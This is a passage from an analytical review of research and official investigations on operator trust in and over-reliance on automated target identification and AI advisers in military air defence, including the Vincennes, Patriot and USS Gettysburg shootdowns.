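| MAST score, from 9 to 36 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Correct decisions | 77% | 75% |
| Time per decision | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds |

Officers rated the better version higher on all nine criteria. They also trusted it more on the Jian scale, but not significantly more on a second trust questionnaire. They took longer to decide with it, and their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

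The officers may have been no more accurate than the AI alone. The AI was right about 60 percent of the time on the 40 difficult pairs and over 95 percent of the time on the 40 easy ones, so an officer who always accepted its answer would have been right about 78 percent of the time.

The second system summarised documents for intelligence analysts investigating a fictional terrorist threat. Only 23 analysts took part, so the results are much less certain. Those who used the better version gave it a higher MAST score, but their reports earned slightly lower marks, an average of 2.8 compared with 3.3 for the other analysts.

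In both experiments, users who gave a system a high MAST score also tended to trust it. This is partly because each person gave both ratings after using the system, so anyone who liked it would probably rate it highly on both. Salehi and colleagues concluded that MAST can help in designing systems that people trust, but that a high score may not mean better performance. A buyer who relied only on MAST scores could choose a persuasive system over an accurate one.

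### Displays that adapt to the operator's trust

An adaptive display would try to correct an operator's trust during a mission, perhaps by showing more information when trust is too low or too high. It would need to measure trust without interrupting the work. Hartzler and colleagues asked people for short trust ratings while they supervised simulated drones. Scielzo and Lin followed this up with an F-16 simulator study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025).

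Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each mission, the aircraft combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five tracks, which could be real targets or decoys. Participants had to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack, but they could check the score by opening the data from each aircraft. They could rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time on a tablet in the cockpit, which blinked if they had not entered a rating for 45 seconds.

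Trust averaged 3.8 in the missions with better recommendations and 2.4 in those with worse ones. These ratings did not significantly predict how often participants followed a recommendation or how accurately they identified tracks. A longer questionnaire after each mission did, with correlations of .48 and .41. But Scielzo and Lin calculated these correlations across both kinds of mission, so the quality of the recommendations could have changed trust and behaviour together, as the warning did in Daly's experiment.

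Scielzo and Lin concluded that the first few recommendations set the level of trust for the whole mission. According to their results, trust was high when three good recommendations came before two bad ones and low when three bad ones came before two good ones. But the high-trust mission also had more good recommendations, which could explain the difference. For two of the four missions, the sequences in their description of the design differ from those in their results, so it is uncertain what participants saw.

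They also looked for signs of trust in the pilots' heart rates, a measure that would spare operators from rating their own trust. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the sensors, and much of the data was lost. Heart rates differed slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, around the moments when pilots learned whether a decision had been right.

Scielzo and Lin proposed an adaptive display but did not test it. The display would need an accurate estimate of the system's current reliability as well as a measure of the operator's trust, because a trust rating of 2 out of 5 is about right for a poor system but too low for a good one. If an enemy had altered the data without anyone noticing, the reliability estimate would be too high, and the display might encourage a suspicious operator to trust the system.

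*Adjust for Trust* describes an AI assistant that adapts in this way by adding an explanation when a user's trust is low. The user then can't make a final decision until 15 seconds after the advice appears. The wait gives people time to read and may improve their decisions by itself, but it would take up a quarter of the minute the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado.

### Training with failures

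Seeing a system fail in training prepares operators better than being warned that it can fail. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the first time the system missed a fault after training, two of the 11 people who had seen it miss faults in training also overlooked the fault, compared with eight of the ten who had only been warned.

The difference disappeared at the next miss, which two of 11 people in one group and two of nine in the other overlooked. People who had only been warned had learned about as much from one failure during the task as the others had learned from training. With training, though, people can learn the lesson before a failure does any damage.

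The lesson was also narrow, and about three-quarters of participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had the opposite pattern. Seeing wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look for faults when the system reported none. Air-defence crews would probably need to practise with both false labels and aircraft the system fails to report.

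Seeing a wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to follow another one for at least a couple of hours. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis near the start. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen an earlier error followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference is large, but so few students followed the wrong diagnosis that the evidence is modest (an exact test gives a p-value of about .05).

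Checking the data did not always stop students from following the wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who followed it, five had opened all the data they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Instructors might therefore do better to ask trainees what the data mean, not just whether they looked.

Practice in diagnosing faults by hand may help too. Reichenbach and colleagues accepted only students who had passed a test of this skill. Those students checked more than 90 percent of the relevant data, and one in eight followed the wrong diagnosis. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, participants checked about 60 percent of the data. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither compared people who had more practice with people who had less.

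Training can reduce automation bias, even if it cannot eliminate it. Reichenbach and colleagues found fewer errors among students who had already seen the system fail. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect.

### Teaching operators what to doubt

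Creating doubt about safeguards, as Fields suggested, could make operators sceptical of everything, and checking everything takes time. If a crew receives 60 labels an hour and each check takes ten seconds, checking them all would take ten minutes of every hour, while checking only the ten most doubtful would take less than two.

Scepticism need not slow people down. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen an early error checked slightly more of the data (97 percent compared with 92 percent) without taking significantly longer. But both groups were already checking nearly everything, so the time had little room to increase.

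Telling operators when a system is likely to be wrong should be more efficient. For example, operators told to distrust labels based on a particular damaged radar would know which tracks to check. Participants in Knocton and colleagues' study seemed to weigh alerts more sensibly when they knew the false-alarm rate, although this did not make them better at finding mines.

The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study may have learned a more selective caution. They were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI, which might explain why they followed less of the wrong advice, but the study had no cadets without this teaching to compare them with.

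To avoid teaching operators to distrust labels in general, instructors could mix false labels with true ones that look suspicious, and count rejecting a true label as an error too.

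## Do the findings hold in real air defence and with current AI?

Participants in the experiments risked points rather than lives, and most worked alone for a few hours or less on a system that was new to them. Real operators work in crews with a chain of command and follow rules of engagement (orders on when they may fire). They train for months and may watch a screen for weeks before anything attacks. Official investigations of mistaken shootdowns show how much these conditions matter. The machine clearly supplied the false identification only in the Patriot shootdowns, so the other cases are not clear examples of an operator accepting a machine's false label.

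Danger to the crew also affects how sure a captain should be before firing. The scoring in Fields's drone experiment rewarded caution, but on a ship, a missed attacker can kill the crew. A captain who considers missing an attacker nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet should fire if the aircraft is more than 10 percent likely to be hostile. If the captain considers shooting down a friendly jet nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 percent. A crew that fires on weak evidence may therefore be acting out of fear of an attack rather than overconfidence in its equipment.

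### The Vincennes crew was wrong and its data were right

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the Airbus was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. But the ship's recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

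The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 probably began with a quirk of the IFF equipment. An operator selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The area his equipment was querying did not move with the aircraft, so he probably received a military code from an aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display.

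Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending. This table compares the recorded altitudes with what two of them later remembered. One gave the first recollection and the other gave the remaining two.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Remembered altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,000–8,000 feet |

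Some of these memories may have formed after the launch. Investigators traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling towards the sea. But the captain did hear reports of a descent before he fired.

The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. Three other crew members supported the main report of a descent, but they may have been repeating what they had heard, in which case their agreement added little evidence. Another officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement.

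This was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the crew trusted one another over correct data from the machine. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress distort evidence to fit what they expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, including the gunboat battle and intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend. After a missile attack on the USS Stark killed 37 sailors in 1987, the Navy had also told commanders in the Gulf they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

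The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. This is plausible but uncertain. The data showed that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian code, but a military aircraft could also have used that code, and the aircraft was still heading towards the ship without answering warnings. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal.

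### The Patriot crew followed its training

The British Tornado shot down in 2003 is a much clearer case of over-reliance. The Patriot display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew received no IFF reply and fired.

The IFF query added almost no new information. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew, so the same fault helped to produce the false label and then seemed to confirm it. The software's other criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.

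The crew had few better sources of information. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given it little practice in recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The crew relied too much on a wrong label, but this was not clearly automation bias, because the crew had little other evidence to neglect.

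Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, investigated both shootdowns. It found that Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days there were only nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

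Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. In Fields's missile experiment, officers in the spoofed groups saw four false labels among 23 tracks. Experimenters need frequent errors to get enough data in an hour, but this gives participants far more chances than real crews have to learn that a system can be wrong. Even so, most people in Sibley and colleagues' experiment overlooked a miss, and crews who wait weeks for an error may do worse.

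Rare errors can still make a label untrustworthy if real threats are also rare. The Defense Science Board described no attacks by anti-radiation missiles during the campaign. If there were none, Patriot was wrong every time it labelled a target as an anti-radiation missile, however well it recognised ballistic missiles.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist with decades of experience of Patriot, blamed both the design and the training. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argued that the Army had automated the system with too little thought for its operators' role, and had taught them routine drills instead of the judgement they needed to overrule it. Hawley also doubted that people could monitor a machine through long quiet periods and then take over effectively within seconds. His explanation fits both official investigations, but it rests on experience and analysis of incidents, not on a comparison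 of crews with different training.

### The Gettysburg crew trusted equipment that was failing

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet.

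The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. According to Air Force Times, the crew wrongly believed IFF and Link 16, a data link that shares aircraft positions, were working properly. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had failed repeatedly in the weeks before. Observers on the Gettysburg also thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

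A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence that an object is hostile when the equipment is faulty. Suppose one in ten approaching objects is hostile, and no hostile object sends a friendly reply. If IFF fails to recognise 2 percent of friendly aircraft, an object that gives no reply is 85 percent likely to be hostile. If it fails to recognise half of them, the figure is 18 percent. Someone who knew about the fault could have reached a very different conclusion from the same screen, but operators who had just come on shift did not know about it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

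No experiment described so far tested this situation, in which people trust a broken check. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiments, for example, the students' raw data were always correct.

Other sources of information were also unreliable that night. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a radar aircraft overhead had technical problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The IFF problem was partly a software fault that also affected other ships.

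The investigators found that people across the carrier's group of ships, including the crew, still had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). They blamed the crew for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). The officer on watch for the group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report that the ship had fired.

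The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and crew members' failure to challenge mistakes forcefully. That summary leaves out the equipment faults. Either better teamwork or working equipment might have prevented the shootdown.

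### Do organisation and doctrine matter more than attitudes?

General trust in machines seems to explain little about these incidents, although the investigators did not measure it. Training, procedures and communication are more obvious causes. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to a separate US Department of Defense account, computers at first directed Patriot's responses automatically, and soldiers had no role in decisions to fire. Units then changed their procedures so that operators decided. This reduced reliance on the machine, whether or not the soldiers trusted it less.

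In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill argue more broadly that commanders and operators need to trust an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs. They also need to trust the surrounding organisation, which Balis and O'Neill consider the hardest kind of trust to achieve and arguably the most important. They expect armed forces that keep their old structures to use AI poorly, so they want changes to training, careers, headquarters and the way commanders make decisions. Their argument draws on earlier research and interviews, and they did not test whether these changes work.

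In Daly's experiment, a briefing about an enemy attack sharply reduced reliance on automation. Neither Fields nor Ranes and colleagues found a clear effect of general trust. What an organisation tells its operators may therefore affect reliance much more than the attitudes they arrive with.

Most experiments cannot fairly compare the effects of doctrine and trust, because they give everyone the same orders. If doctrine does not vary, it cannot explain differences between participants, even if it largely determines what all of them do. Investigations of shootdowns cannot settle the question either, because they leave out crews who worked under the same doctrine and made no mistake. *Meaning-less Human Control* adds the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but more shootdowns do not provide that comparison. A better test would give similar crews different standing orders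 and measure their trust beforehand.

Sources also disagree about what organisations should change. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, but Balis and O'Neill argue that more human oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse. The incidents give some support to both views. The crew of the Vincennes controlled the decision and got it wrong despite having correct data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision, but had little evidence for overruling the software. Giving operators more control will help only if they also get better information and time to use it.

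Accountability may also affect operators' decisions. After the Vincennes shootdown, General Crist sent the air warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but the secretary of defence ordered it withdrawn. The Gettysburg investigators held the captain responsible for an imprudent decision, although they found that people at several levels could have prevented it.

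The prospect of blame could make operators check more carefully, or it could make them follow the machine, since obeying procedure gives them a defence if the label is wrong. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the organisation punishes people for firing wrongly, for failing to fire, or for departing from procedure. We can learn little about this from experiments in which participants lose only points.

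### Trust among people at work

Researchers have found a link between trust and behaviour outside the laboratory. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers, each with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. Signallers could let the system run or intervene to change its decisions. An observer recorded what they were doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signallers then answered a questionnaire.

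Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they trusted the system and understood how it worked. The difference in trust was equivalent to a correlation of about .6, far above Patton's average of .15 across many experiments. But Balfe and colleagues compared only the signallers who intervened most and least, which exaggerates the correlation, and there were only 13 of them.

Seven of the 19 statements tested showed significant differences, when chance alone would produce about one. The link is therefore probably real, although the seven results are not independent evidence because the answers were related to one another. The link could run in either direction. Signallers completed the questionnaire after working, and someone who had just corrected the system many times might trust it less as a result.

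Trust may predict behaviour better when people have years of experience with a system. Signallers know when their system tends to make poor choices, while participants in most experiments have barely used theirs. This fits Fishbein and Ajzen's principle that specific attitudes predict specific acts.

Balfe and colleagues found that signallers' behaviour was more closely linked to understanding than to reliability. The signallers all used the same highly reliable system, so reliability could not explain much of the difference in their behaviour unless they perceived it differently. In laboratory studies, experimenters deliberately make some systems less reliable than others, so reliability has much more chance to affect behaviour. This may be why the laboratory results seem to contradict Balfe and colleagues' finding.

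The signallers also spent about 48 percent of their time doing nothing but monitoring the system, and none left the desk for as long as three minutes. Those who monitored least did not report significantly more trust. These findings are somewhat reassuring about quiet periods, but trains kept arriving and the signallers regularly had reason to step in, whereas an air-defence crew may have nothing to do for days.

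Military researchers have begun to study trust in AI weapons during exercises. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe six events with 114 US soldiers. The events included a tabletop war game, a virtual battlefield, mock battles and live firing. The soldiers used or assessed armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns, and some also used AI software for planning missions. The researchers recorded conversations and video, surveyed the soldiers before and after they used the equipment, and measured reliance in the virtual battlefield.

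Mezzacappa and colleagues published their methods before their results on trust, so their work does not yet show whether the laboratory findings hold for these soldiers. Their questionnaire illustrates why trust in weapons is hard to measure. It asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as avoiding fratricide and providing covering fire. The answers formed four groups, including ones about whether the device followed the plan, whether it seemed dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust.

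The exercises also exposed soldiers to equipment failures that simulations often omit. One live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. In another, a robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers could complete a round of practice. A soldier who is willing to follow an AI system's advice may still leave the equipment behind because it breaks.

### Fluent advice from systems that keep changing

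Patriot and Aegis attach labels to tracks. Newer AI systems can also write an assessment of what is happening and propose what to do. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment received much simpler advice, a verdict on one aircraft.

A written assessment is harder to accept or reject as a whole, because it can contain both true and false claims. If it makes 20 claims, each 98 percent likely to be right, and errors are independent, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. Checking all 20 at ten seconds each would take more than three minutes, but the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If one claim were false, an operator who had time to check only five at random would have a one-in-four chance of finding it.

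Fluent, confident text from AI could also draw an operator's attention away from correct data. The Vincennes's air warfare officer listened to confident spoken reports and did not look at the altitude on his console. Designers could reduce this risk by showing key readings beside the text, such as an aircraft's recorded altitude next to a sentence saying it is descending. The Vincennes investigators similarly asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the ship's large display.

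Frequent updates make it harder for operators to learn how far to trust a system. If a crew has seen 60 correct answers in a row, the system's error rate is probably below 5 percent, provided that the answers are typical of its work. After an update, that record may no longer apply. A crew that then sees only ten correct answers before the next update cannot rule out an error rate of 25 percent. Operators can also trust an updated system too little if they keep avoiding a function that engineers have fixed.

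Conventional software has this problem too, and the Navy has been changing Aegis software to correct faults found in the Red Sea. But engineers can usually trace which rules have changed in conventional software. Retraining an AI model can alter its answers in ways the engineers did not intend, including on tasks that seemed unrelated to the change.

AI systems that handle many kinds of question also have different error rates for different kinds. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time on routine questions and 45 percent of the time on unusual ones. If nine in ten questions are routine, it is right 90 percent of the time overall. An operator who knows only the overall figure will trust the system slightly too little on routine questions and far too much on unusual ones, which a surprise attack is likely to raise.

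Patriot's reliability already varied by task in 2003. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded, but it also classified two friendly aircraft as missiles. With a fluent AI system, the answer can also depend on how the operator words the question, so two operators could ask about the same track and receive different advice. Armed forces would need to test each version of such a system on different tasks and with different wordings, and tell crews where it performs badly. Even then, the results would be a poor guide to how it answers questions the testers had not anticipated.
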